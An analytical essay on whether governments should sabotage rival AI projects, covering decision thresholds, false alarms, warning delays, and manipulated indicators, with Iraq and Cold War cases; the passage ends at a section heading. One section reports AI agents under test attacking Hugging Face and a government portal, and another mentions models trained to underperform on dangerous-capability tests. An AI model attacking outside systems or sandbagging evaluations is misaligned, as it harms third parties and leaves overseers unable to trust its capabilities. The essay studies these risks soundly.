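In the early 1960s, American officials considering an attack on China's nuclear program were wrong about which fuel its first bomb would use and how soon it would be ready. A government watching a rival's AI project will probably have evidence at least as mixed. It might know that the rival has bought more chips and stopped releasing models, while its only source inside the laboratory insists that people still direct the research. The government could act on a false alarm, when the rival hasn't crossed the threshold, or wait for more evidence and miss a real crossing.

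### A simple rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss if a dangerous project succeeds, and *E* the expected cost of acting, including any retaliation. The government's expected losses are then:

| | Project is dangerous | Project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | *L* | 0 |
| Act | *E* + (1 − *s*)*L* | *E* |

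On average, waiting costs *pL* and acting costs *E* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Acting is better only if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *E*.

Dividing both sides by *sL* gives the lowest probability of danger that justifies acting, *E*/(*sL*).

The rule leaves out a good deal. For instance, *E* should be higher if the project is harmless, because other countries would probably punish the attack more severely. But the rule separates how likely the danger is from how bad it would be, which people easily confuse in a crisis.

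### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of projects like the rival's are dangerous, and that officials believe this before seeing any new evidence. Suppose also that their indicators raise an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones.

Out of 1,000 such projects, 50 are dangerous, of which 40 set off an alarm and 10 do not. Of the 950 harmless projects, 95 also set one off. Only 40 of the 135 alarms come from dangerous projects, so a project that sets off an alarm has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

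This probability is low, even though the indicators catch 80 percent of dangerous projects, because harmless projects are much more common. It depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1 percent, a project that set off an alarm would have an 81 percent chance of being dangerous. At 20 percent, the chance would be 17 percent. Nobody knows the real rates for AI, because intelligence agencies have no past superintelligence projects on which to test their methods.

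Now suppose that *s* is 0.5 and *E* is 20. The table shows how the decision changes with *L*.

| Loss if a dangerous project succeeds (*L*) | Probability needed to act | After an alarm (30%) | After no alarm (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | Waits | Waits |
| 1,000 | 4% | Acts | Waits |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | Acts | Acts |

When *L* is 1,000, the government acts on every alarm even though about 70 percent of them are false. It would also attack if it had no indicators, because its initial 5 percent estimate is above the 4 percent threshold. Better monitoring would then help mainly by clearing harmless projects. When *L* is 10,000, the government attacks whether or not there is an alarm.

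A government that believes it could lose everything can therefore justify an attack on almost any evidence. Raising its estimate of the loss strengthens the case for attack just as exaggerating its intelligence reports would. That estimate is the hardest of the four estimates to check, because nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do.

### Whether total stakes really settle the matter

This conclusion depends on *E* staying fixed while *L* grows, which is doubtful if the rival has nuclear weapons. Suppose that sabotage has a chance *w* of starting a war as bad as the outcome the government fears, in addition to its ordinary cost of 20. Then *E* is 20 + *wL*, and the probability needed to act is

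(20 + *wL*) / (*sL*).

As *L* grows, this threshold approaches *w*/*s* instead of zero. If *w* is 5 percent and *s* is 0.5, the government should never act on less than a 10 percent chance of danger, however terrible it thinks a rival's superintelligence would be. If *w* is 20 percent, it needs a 40 percent chance and should wait even after an alarm. So a government that believes the stakes are total still needs evidence unless it also believes that it can attack without much risk of an equally total war.

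The stakes may also be less than total. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A first strike that disarmed a well-prepared nuclear power would be extremely complicated, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear rival, which would put an upper limit on *L*.

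But a government bases its decision on its own estimate of *L*. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's argument therefore reduces the danger only if leaders believe it.

Waiting can also produce better evidence. In the example, suppose the government runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. Another alarm would raise the probability of danger from 30 to 77 percent, while a clear result would lower it to 9 percent. If *L* is 100, the government should act only after a second alarm, so the test is useful. If *L* is 1,000, it would act in either case and has no reason to wait for the result. If two agencies rely on the same informant, their reports are not independent and should count as one piece of evidence.

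### The consequences of each error

In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes both false alarms and missed warnings as potentially existential errors. A false alarm could lead officials to activate their sabotage plans, or trigger plans already set to run automatically. The rival could then retaliate, and the conflict could escalate. After a missed warning, the rival might get superintelligence first and become too powerful to oppose. Arnold thinks a frightened government might decide that the rival's retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination, and attack.

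He also describes a spiral in which each state expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is close. Each then has a reason to strike first and knows that the other is thinking the same way. Game theory gives this fear some support. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, RAND), two states choose once and both sabotage each other. Root later adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

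A missed warning would probably become obvious once the rival used its new system, but a false alarm might never be discovered, because the attacker could claim that its sabotage had stopped the project in time. The victim would know the claim was false and might conclude that restraint had not protected it. Iraq began a secret weapons program after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor, which suggests that a false alarm could help create the danger the attacker feared.

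### When the pressure to attack is greatest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when fear of a rival's AGI might lead to war. RAND published a later version of their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They treat the pressure to attack as depending on four variables:

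1. the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect;
2. how well the available forms of attack would work;
3. how much those attacks would cost;
4. whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including demands it might make once it was stronger.

These variables correspond fairly closely to the terms in the decision rule. The second is *s* and the third is *E*. The first and fourth mostly determine *L*, because losing ground to a rival matters much more if the rival is likely to exploit its advantage. The framework gives less direct guidance on *p*, which concerns whether a particular project is dangerous.

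*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes research finding that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. It has more reason to fight if it believes in an intelligence recursion, because a small lead could then quickly become permanent.

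Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low. They developed three scenarios and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A likely reason is that a state with AGI could use it to make an attack easier and more effective. It would also know from experience what its rival was about to gain. MAIM mostly concerns attacks to prevent a monopoly.

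They also suggested that leaders might still "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and believed they could use force without starting a general war. This is the same condition that limited the effect of total stakes in the arithmetic above.

As a remedy, they suggest spreading data centers out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that an attack on a few sites couldn't stop a project. This would discourage attacks by lowering *s* and making them take more resources, but it conflicts with MAIM, which relies on the threat of attack to discourage projects and so needs them to stay vulnerable.

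Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. The obvious course is to warn leaders that AI could transform the world, but leaders who believe the warning may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be hard to defend. It is probably better to explain the downsides of an attack, and the doubts about AI's military effects, as carefully as AI's power.

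### Why rational governments attack harmless states

The decision rule treats *p* as a fact about the rival. But whether a rival starts a secret project depends partly on how likely it thinks other states are to attack, and whether they attack depends on how often they expect such projects. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models this problem as a game between a state that might secretly build a new weapon and an adversary that might attack to stop it.

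Earlier theories held that large and rapid shifts in power were enough to cause preventive wars. Debs and Monteiro object that most such shifts come from decisions to invest in weapons, which the threat of attack can deter. If a state's adversary can see the investment perfectly, the state doesn't invest and there is peace. This supports MAIM, provided that states can see each other's AI projects clearly. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it is too late to stop. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

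A simplified version of the game, using the rule above, shows that attacks made without proof can fall mostly on states that are building nothing. The watched state would be tempted to build in secret if the adversary never attacked without proof. If the adversary always attacked, a secret program would gain the watched state nothing, so it wouldn't build one. In the stable outcome, the adversary sometimes attacks without proof, and the watched state builds just often enough that the adversary expects to do equally well by attacking or waiting. This happens when *p* equals *E*/(*sL*). With *L* at 1,000 and the other values as before, *p* is 4 percent, so 96 percent of the attacks made without proof hit a state that is building nothing.

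More effective attacks make this proportion worse. If sabotage always worked, *p* would fall to 2 percent, because fewer states would risk a secret program and adversaries would attack on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro's fuller model leads to a similar conclusion. For MAIM, this means that if threats of sabotage deterred nearly every dangerous project, most projects that states sabotaged on unclear evidence would be harmless.

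### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The attacks of September 11, 2001, made American officials much more afraid that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists, which raised their estimate of *L*. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. That month, President Bush said that the United States could not wait for "final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud.

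Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had encouraged some of the suspicion by being evasive about what weapons he had.

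Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War* calls this kind of outcome "accidental preventive war", which looks foolish afterward but could have been a reasonable response to what the government knew. The explanation assumes that the United States lacked good intelligence on the Iraqi program. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), the political scientists Debs and Monteiro defended their account against David Lake, who had put more weight on misperception and biased judgment. Lake replied on The Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. He welcomed their model as an important addition to theories of war but disputed several points about Iraq.

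It is hard to tell from the decision alone which explanation is right. The inspectors' failure to find anything should have lowered *p*. A biased government might have ignored their report, but a rational government that put *L* high enough could have accepted the report and still attacked. In the earlier example with *L* at 1,000, the government likewise acts even if its second test is clear.

The American government was also badly wrong about *E*. Before the invasion, the White House budget director estimated that a war would cost $50–60 billion. It cost more than $800 billion, and nearly 4,500 American service members and over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. A theory of rational mistakes about a hidden program doesn't explain this error well, because the United States knew far more about its own war plans than about Iraq's weapons. A government considering sabotage of an AI project should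 therefore test its assumptions about the response as rigorously as its intelligence on the project.

The memory of Iraq may have made Bush more cautious in 2007, when he declined to bomb Syria's reactor. But Iraq is a limited guide to AI, because the United States was attacking a much weaker country and had months to let inspectors work. A government that suspected a nuclear-armed rival of starting an intelligence recursion would have more to lose by attacking and might have less time to check.

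### Whether a longer race is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, who with Fuhrmann compiled the data on attacks against nuclear programs, argues in her chapter of the essay collection that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or where their red lines are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and may strike before they fall behind. Kreps sees a precedent in the early Cold War, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

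She concludes that faster progress could be safer if governments can observe it. Her argument assumes they can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the details of the models stay secret. She also expects AGI to help by predicting how a crisis might develop and how each side would interpret the other's actions. Rivals would be less likely to misunderstand each other if their systems made similar forecasts.

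Her argument holds only if shortening the dangerous period doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose that each year of ambiguity has a 3 percent chance of producing a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one is then about 46 percent over 20 years, compared with 14 percent over five. But if racing raises the annual risk to 12 percent, the chance over five years is 47 percent, about the same as over 20 years at the lower risk.

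Burdette and Demelash found that expecting rapid change increases the pressure to attack, because a government that falls behind has less time to recover. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that fierce competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. He adds that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

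Kreps acknowledges that transparency presents a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could lose its advantage. China, for example, might see secrecy as a way to get ahead. She replies that states could open up in small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. She also accepts that a slower race could produce many secret systems that are nearly AGI and fail unpredictably, and that governments could make worse decisions if they trusted an AI's forecasts too much.

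Most of the benefit in her argument seems to come from transparency rather than speed. Debs and Monteiro's model is consistent with this, since its peaceful outcome depends on states seeing each other's investments clearly. Rivals would have more time to correct a false alarm in a slow race they could observe, while a fast, secret race would leave them about as uncertain as before, with less time to decide.

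## When warning comes too late to act on

A government can read its evidence correctly and still act too late. In October 1950, American-led UN forces were advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who specialized in warnings of attack for three decades, recounts how much warning they had. On October 3, Chinese officials told India's ambassador that China would enter the war if American and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided Korea. UN forces detected Chinese soldiers in Korea around October 26, and later took prisoners and identified the units. By November 15, an interagency committee had concluded that China was likely to intervene on a large scale. But nobody ordered the advance to stop or prepared defenses, and the Chinese offensive of November 26 came close to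 causing a military disaster.

Researchers call the failure to act on a warning in time a warning–response gap. MAIM is vulnerable to it because detecting an intelligence recursion is useless unless someone disables the project in time.

### Why leaders hesitate

George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) examined the gap between warning and response in efforts to keep disputes from becoming violent. It found that specialists agree early warning is important, though they disagree about much else in the field. But according to *Warning Without Response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, even robust warning systems rarely lead to timely political action, and few include measures designed to prevent a conflict. Leaders who accept a warning often have no good option for acting on it.

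In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts studied cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. In an earlier article, according to E-International Relations, he traced intelligence failures mainly to politics and psychology and considered them inevitable. If he is right, better spying on AI laboratories would solve only part of the problem. But the cases in his book all ended in attacks, so they can't show how often leaders were right to ignore similar warnings.

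One reason leaders delay is that they want certainty. Grabo observes that officials sometimes demand proof that nobody could obtain before the event. Schelling, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), describes people who cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", when it is usually too late. Copple argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous gives policymakers a false sense of security.

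One of her cases is the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israel planned on at least 48 hours' notice of an Arab attack, enough time to call up its reserves. It saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering but received definite warning only in the early hours of October 6, about ten hours before the attack. That spring, Israel had also taken costly precautions against an attack that never came, which may have made its leaders more reluctant to take them again. Such precautions can persuade an enemy to call off an attack, so a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

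Officials also have personal reasons to wait. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that officials suffer more visibly for acting on a wrong warning than for failing to act on a right one. Its main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion and publicized the warning, but the response was weaker than the warning justified. This example is less clear than Korea, since stronger measures might not have stopped Russia. But an official deciding whether to recommend sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would have a very strong incentive to wait, because a mistake could start a conflict.

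Some warnings never reach the leaders who need them. Before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, American agencies had a great deal of reliable evidence, but Grabo found that several important reports apparently never reached senior officials. Analysts had too much material to pass on all of it. She also found that a minority within each agency often made the best judgments in a crisis, and that attempts to reach agreement tended to weaken those judgments. The few analysts who understood an unusual change in an AI laboratory's research might likewise have to convince many colleagues before anyone told the president.

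New signs of an attack can also become scarcer in the week or two before it, so an agency that looks only at recent reports may think the danger is receding. Similarly, a laboratory might finish buying chips and hiring researchers months before it started a recursion, leaving foreign analysts with little new to report.

Leaders may overreact after a surprise. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials worried for a long time that the Soviet Union might also invade Romania, even though they had almost no evidence that Soviet troops were gathering at Romania's border. A government that missed one major AI breakthrough might similarly interpret the next delayed product launch as a sign of a secret project.

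### The timing condition

A threshold is useful for stopping a project only if the watching government can complete five stages in time:

1. Detection: an agency obtains evidence that the rival has crossed the threshold.
2. Assessment: analysts work out what the evidence means and how reliable it is.
3. Persuasion: leaders come to believe the assessment.
4. Choice: leaders select a response.
5. Effect: the response disables the project or slows it enough to matter.

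If these stages take *t*₁ to *t*₅ days, the government succeeds only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ < *T*,

where *T* is the number of days between the rival's crossing the threshold and its gaining a decisive capability. At that point, the rival could overpower other states or prevent them from stopping it. The table gives an illustrative schedule.

| Stage | Length | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
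| Detection | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Assessment | 30 days | Day 60 |
| Persuasion and choice | 14 days | Day 74 |
| Effect | 30 days | Day 104 |

If the recursion takes six months, or about 180 days, the government finishes with 76 days to spare. If it takes three weeks, the rival gains a decisive capability nine days before the government detects the recursion.

Real stages can overlap, since analysts usually brief leaders before they have finished. But some of these estimates may be too short. Even OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its preliminary evidence about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability. Israel bombed Syria's reactor at al-Kibar several months after photographs showed what it was. Israel could take that long because the reactor had not started, so the case doesn't show how quickly a government could act if it had to.

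How quickly an attack takes effect depends on the kind of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would do little to stop a laboratory that is already using AI to develop better AI on chips it has. An attack on the software could work sooner, but Abecassis of MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI progress but never stopped it. He notes that the sample is limited.

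Slowing a project can still give a government enough time for a stronger response. Suppose a recursion would take 90 days, too short for the 104-day schedule. On day 74, leaders order a quick cyberattack that halves the project's speed and a stronger measure that takes 30 days to work. The remaining 16 days of research now take 32, so the rival would finish on day 106, two days after the stronger measure takes effect.

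### How long OpenAI took to notice its agents' attacks

Two incidents in 2026 show that even a developer can be slow to find out what its own systems have done. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on July 20, four days after that disclosure.

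Another discovery took longer. In August, OpenAI learned of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. Depending on the exact dates, the delay was one to three months, longer than a fast recursion might last.

It is hard to say whether a foreign intelligence agency would have been faster. An agency watching for a recursion would have less access than OpenAI had to its own systems, but it would know what to look for, whereas OpenAI apparently did not expect the attacks. In a planned recursion, the laboratory's managers would know from the start, and a spy might learn of it from them.

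The incidents are more relevant to an unplanned recursion, in which agents start improving their successors without permission. A foreign agency that relied on the managers' messages would learn of the recursion no sooner than the managers did. If the managers took a week to notice, a three-week recursion would be one-third over before the agency could learn of it.

### The dispute over speed

The timing condition depends largely on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. MIRI's Abecassis writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Abecassis gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take the claim to mean "days to weeks" and reply that most projections range from months to years. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, considers an even shorter period, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff"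 that lasts minutes, hours or days. No government could complete the five stages in that time.

Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, though he would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress. If progress is too slow, he adds, the leading state may never gain a decisive advantage, so its rivals have less reason to attack. MAIM therefore works best at intermediate speeds, when a recursion is fast enough to threaten rivals but slow enough for them to stop.

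Sam Altman has suggested that AI might do a decade of research "in a year, or a month", a range that covers both sides of this dispute. Suppose a decade of research at the ordinary pace separates the threshold from decisive capability. If AI makes research *S* times faster, closing that gap takes 10/*S* years.

| Research speedup | Length of the recursion | Is a 104-day response fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
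| 2× | 5 years | Yes |
| 10× | 1 year | Yes |
| 35× | Just over 104 days | Yes, barely |
| 120× | 1 month | No |

Nobody knows whether a decade is the right distance, and the actual speedup would change as the systems improved. But the calculation shows that both sides could agree that AI will greatly accelerate research and still disagree about whether rivals could stop it.

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its research, and OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These recent estimates from developers make it less likely that a very fast recursion had already begun, but they are a poor guide to how fast one would go, because people were still directing the research and, by Amdahl's law, much of the speedup could come at the very end of automation.

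### Setting the threshold earlier

A government that fears a three-week recursion could choose a threshold that its rival would cross earlier. For a 104-day response to finish by the end of those three weeks, the rival would have to cross the threshold at least 83 days before the recursion began.

An earlier threshold also catches more harmless projects. The table imagines three thresholds that one dangerous project and various harmless ones cross.

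| Threshold | Time until decisive capability | Time left after a 104-day response | Harmless projects that cross it | Share of crossings that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated research | 21 days | None (83 days too late) | 0 | 100% |
| Mostly automated research | 120 days | 16 days | 4 | 20% |
| A very large cluster of chips | 400 days | 296 days | 49 | 2% |

If the stakes justify attacking at a 4 percent chance of danger, as in one of the earlier examples, the government could act as soon as a rival crossed the middle threshold. At the chip threshold, the government would need more evidence first and would have 296 days to look for it, but leaders who wanted certainty might spend that time waiting and end up no better prepared.

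The Cuban Missile Crisis gives some idea of how much sooner a government could act under a lower standard of proof. Grabo describes a study that used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, to reassess the evidence available beforehand. In mid-September 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, a week before the United States discovered the missiles, the odds were even. By this estimate, a government willing to act at a probability of 25 percent could have moved up to three weeks sooner than one that required 50 percent. But the researchers already knew how the crisis had turned out, and analysts at the time might have weighed the evidence differently.

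A government could also use an early threshold to prepare and a later one to act. Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which can come months before an attack without indicating when it will happen, from tactical warning that enemy forces are already moving. A government could treat a very large new cluster of chips as strategic warning, without attacking it merely for its size. Leaders could then agree on what evidence would convince them of a recursion, and agencies could improve their access to the laboratory. If signs of a recursion appeared later, agencies would detect them sooner, and leaders would need less time to be convinced and to choose a response.

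The early warning could be useful even if it were incomplete. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings range from full success to complete failure. For instance, an agency might be wrong about the date but identify the right laboratory, which would still help it decide where to place its spies.

### Authorizing a response in advance

Leaders could save time by making some decisions before a crisis. Delaney suggests contingency plans, which would give leaders better options if they suddenly decided to stop a rival's project. Leaders would still have to approve any attack. They could go further and authorize an agency to attack once it had confirmed certain facts, or allow software to start the attack as soon as an indicator crossed the threshold.

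Under the illustrative schedule, these arrangements save less time than one might expect.

| Arrangement | What remains before and during the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide during the crisis | All five stages | 104 days |
| An agency has authority in advance | Detection, assessment and effect | 90 days |
| Software attacks upon detection | Detection and effect | 60 days |

An automatic attack would therefore be useful for recursions lasting between 60 and 104 days. It would be too slow for a three-week recursion and unnecessary for a six-month one. To stop a three-week recursion, the government would also need much faster detection and an attack that worked within days.

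An automatic attack saves time mainly by skipping assessment, when analysts have a chance to catch false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, the indicators raised 135 alarms, 95 of them false. If analysts could clear 90 percent of the false alarms, the government would attack about 10 harmless projects, rather than all 95 with an automatic response.

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, quickly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, a factor the warning system did not include. Real missiles would have arrived within about half an hour, so their failure to arrive would have disproved the warning. A false alarm about an AI project could go uncorrected for months, since there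 might be no similar event to disprove it.

Nuclear policy offers a precedent for authorizing an attack in advance without automating it. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president. The commanders still had to use judgment, but this condition was narrower and easier to recognize than "fully autonomous" AI research. An agency authorized in advance to sabotage AI projects might have to decide for itself how much human supervision kept research from being fully autonomous, and leaders would probably want to make that political judgment themselves.

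Advance authorization could strengthen deterrence, because a rival that knew about it couldn't count on foreign leaders hesitating. But an order could remain in force after the reasons for it no longer applied. Leaders might authorize sabotage of any laboratory that automated 95 percent of its research, and later learn that this level was common and harmless. An expiry date would force them to reconsider. They could also limit the advance authority to closer surveillance and preparations that do no damage, and reserve the decision to attack for themselves. Under the illustrative schedule, this would delay an attack by at most 14 days compared with authorizing it in advance.

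## Indicators manipulated by the watched state

A rival that knows which indicators matter can manipulate them. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, the indicators raised an alarm for 80 percent of the 50 dangerous ones and 10 percent of the rest, but those rates did not account for attempts at deception.

Suppose that dangerous projects learn to hide, so that only 20 percent of them set off an alarm. Alarms then come from 10 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, and the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 30 percent to about 10 percent. The lack of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because 40 of the other 895 projects are dangerous, or 4.5 percent, compared with 1.2 percent before. A government that knew about the hiding and would attack at a 4 percent chance of danger would now attack even projects that set off no alarm, so concealment by a few laboratories could endanger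 all of them.

Knowing about the indicators can also persuade states to give up dangerous projects. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a paper on arms control with the Soviet Union, points out that this deterrence can make a better system's alarms less conclusive. Suppose better indicators catch 90 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, and that this deters so many states that only 10 projects in 1,000 are dangerous. Nine dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones then set off alarms, so only 15 percent of alarms are correct. But the indicators miss one dangerous project instead of 10, and raise about half as many false alarms as before. Officials who judged the system by how conclusive its alarms were would wrongly think it had got worse.

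### How a watched state can respond

The watched state's simplest response is to understate its progress. A developer can keep its best model private or train it to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In AI Frontiers, Arnold suggests that China might spread false information, perhaps with help from advanced AI, so that the United States underestimates its progress. He thinks this would be rational, because it would protect China's project from sabotage, but destabilizing, especially if the Americans found out. Rivals miss warnings while the deception works, and once they discover it they have reason to distrust honest reassurances too, which makes false alarms more likely.

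A state may exaggerate its progress to look too strong to attack, and a company may do so to attract investors. Foreign officials may take the company's claims seriously. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Exaggeration mainly causes false alarms, but analysts who hear too many empty claims may also ignore a true one.

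Laboratories can also move work to where rivals aren't measuring it. If rivals watch for large training runs, a laboratory can do more with existing models, and if they watch its data centers at home, it can rent computing power abroad. Rivals then miss more of the work they are trying to detect. A larger share of the remaining alarms are also false, because a business with nothing to hide has no reason to move. Rivals could easily mistake the drop in alarms for a sign that their threat is working.

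Measurement errors matter more when a state stays just below the line, as Iran did with its 20 percent uranium. If the line is at 100 and the errors in foreign estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a project at 80 would appear to be over the line only about 2 percent of the time. A project at 95 would appear to be over it 31 percent of the time, and one that had risen to 105 would appear to be under it just as often. An exact threshold therefore encourages states to keep their projects close to it, where foreign agencies are most likely to raise false alarms and to miss real violations.

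### Which indicators are hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in a 1970 book. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, signals are expressions of a state's intentions that are easy to send. Indices are evidence of how the state will behave that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of the state's basic character. A promise not to seek superintelligence is a signal, while a lack of the chips needed to train one would be an index.

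For AI, the cost of faking an indicator depends on which way a state wants to mislead. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Indicator | Exaggerating progress | Hiding progress |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Cheap | Cheap |
| Test scores of released models | Hard, because outsiders can repeat the tests | Cheap, because the developer can withhold its best model |
| Internal messages | Cheap, if the laboratory knows that spies read them | Harder, because researchers need to communicate |
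| Large data centers and their power use | Expensive | Hard, unless the developer scatters the chips |
| Human approval of experiments | Cheap | Cheap |

Of these indicators, only large data centers are hard both to hide and to fake, but they show a project's size and not its purpose. MAIM's main red line is more closely tied to the danger, but a laboratory can easily appear not to have crossed it by keeping people nominally in charge.

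An indicator is reliable only if faking it costs more than the deception is worth. Suppose that hiding an AI project would cost a government 50 and raise the project's chance of surviving sabotage from 10 to 30 percent. If the government values sole superintelligence at 100, hiding is worth 20, so it wouldn't pay 50. If it values sole superintelligence at 1,000, hiding is worth 200, so it would pay 50 and the indicator would be unreliable.

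Patell and Guest see a similar problem in attempts to reassure rivals. An aggressive state might make large sacrifices to look restrained, wait until superior AI made it dominant, and then break its promises. They add that even accurate evidence of a government's intentions can become outdated, because leaders and their aims change.

Reliable evidence may also reveal secrets. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that costly signals can create tensions between transparency, privacy and security. For example, a laboratory could show a rival its complete experiment logs to prove that people were still in charge, but the rival could then copy the research.

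### When doubt protects a weak state

A state without a weapon may want rivals to suspect that it has one. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this as a game between a big power and a small one. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, and the big power decides whether to attack. Inspectors in the model are cheap and never make mistakes.

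The small power doesn't know whether the big power is a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed. The big power doesn't know whether the small power's leader is "normal" or "crazy", meaning more likely to do things like share weapons with terrorists.

If the big power always learns whether the small power has weapons, an unarmed small power faces attack from opportunists as well as hawks. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, the small power therefore always tries to get weapons. Without inspections, some opportunists hold back because the small power might be armed. If weapons are expensive enough, a normal leader of the small power will then sometimes do without them and rely on "deterrence by doubt". Ambiguity can make the big power better off because it is less likely to face an armed opponent, though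 it will sometimes attack an armed opponent by mistake.

The big power's decision comes down to a simple comparison. Let *a* be its gain from attacking, *c* the harm it suffers if its opponent turns out to be armed, and *d* the harm from leaving a crazy leader armed. The model assumes that an armed normal leader does no harm if left alone. If *n* is the probability that the opponent is armed and normal, and *z* the probability that it is armed and crazy, the big power attacks when

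*a* > *nc* − *z*(*d* − *c*).

The table uses made-up values of 10 for *c* and 30 for *d*.

| Big power's view of the leader | Armed and normal (*n*) | Armed and crazy (*z*) | Gain needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably cautious | 30% | 2% | 2.6 |
| Possibly reckless | 22% | 10% | 0.2 |

The small power has a 32 percent chance of being armed in both rows. But once the big power has more reason to think the leader is reckless, almost any gain is enough to justify an attack, so the doubt about weapons that had protected the small power now endangers it.

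### Iraq's ambiguity before 2003

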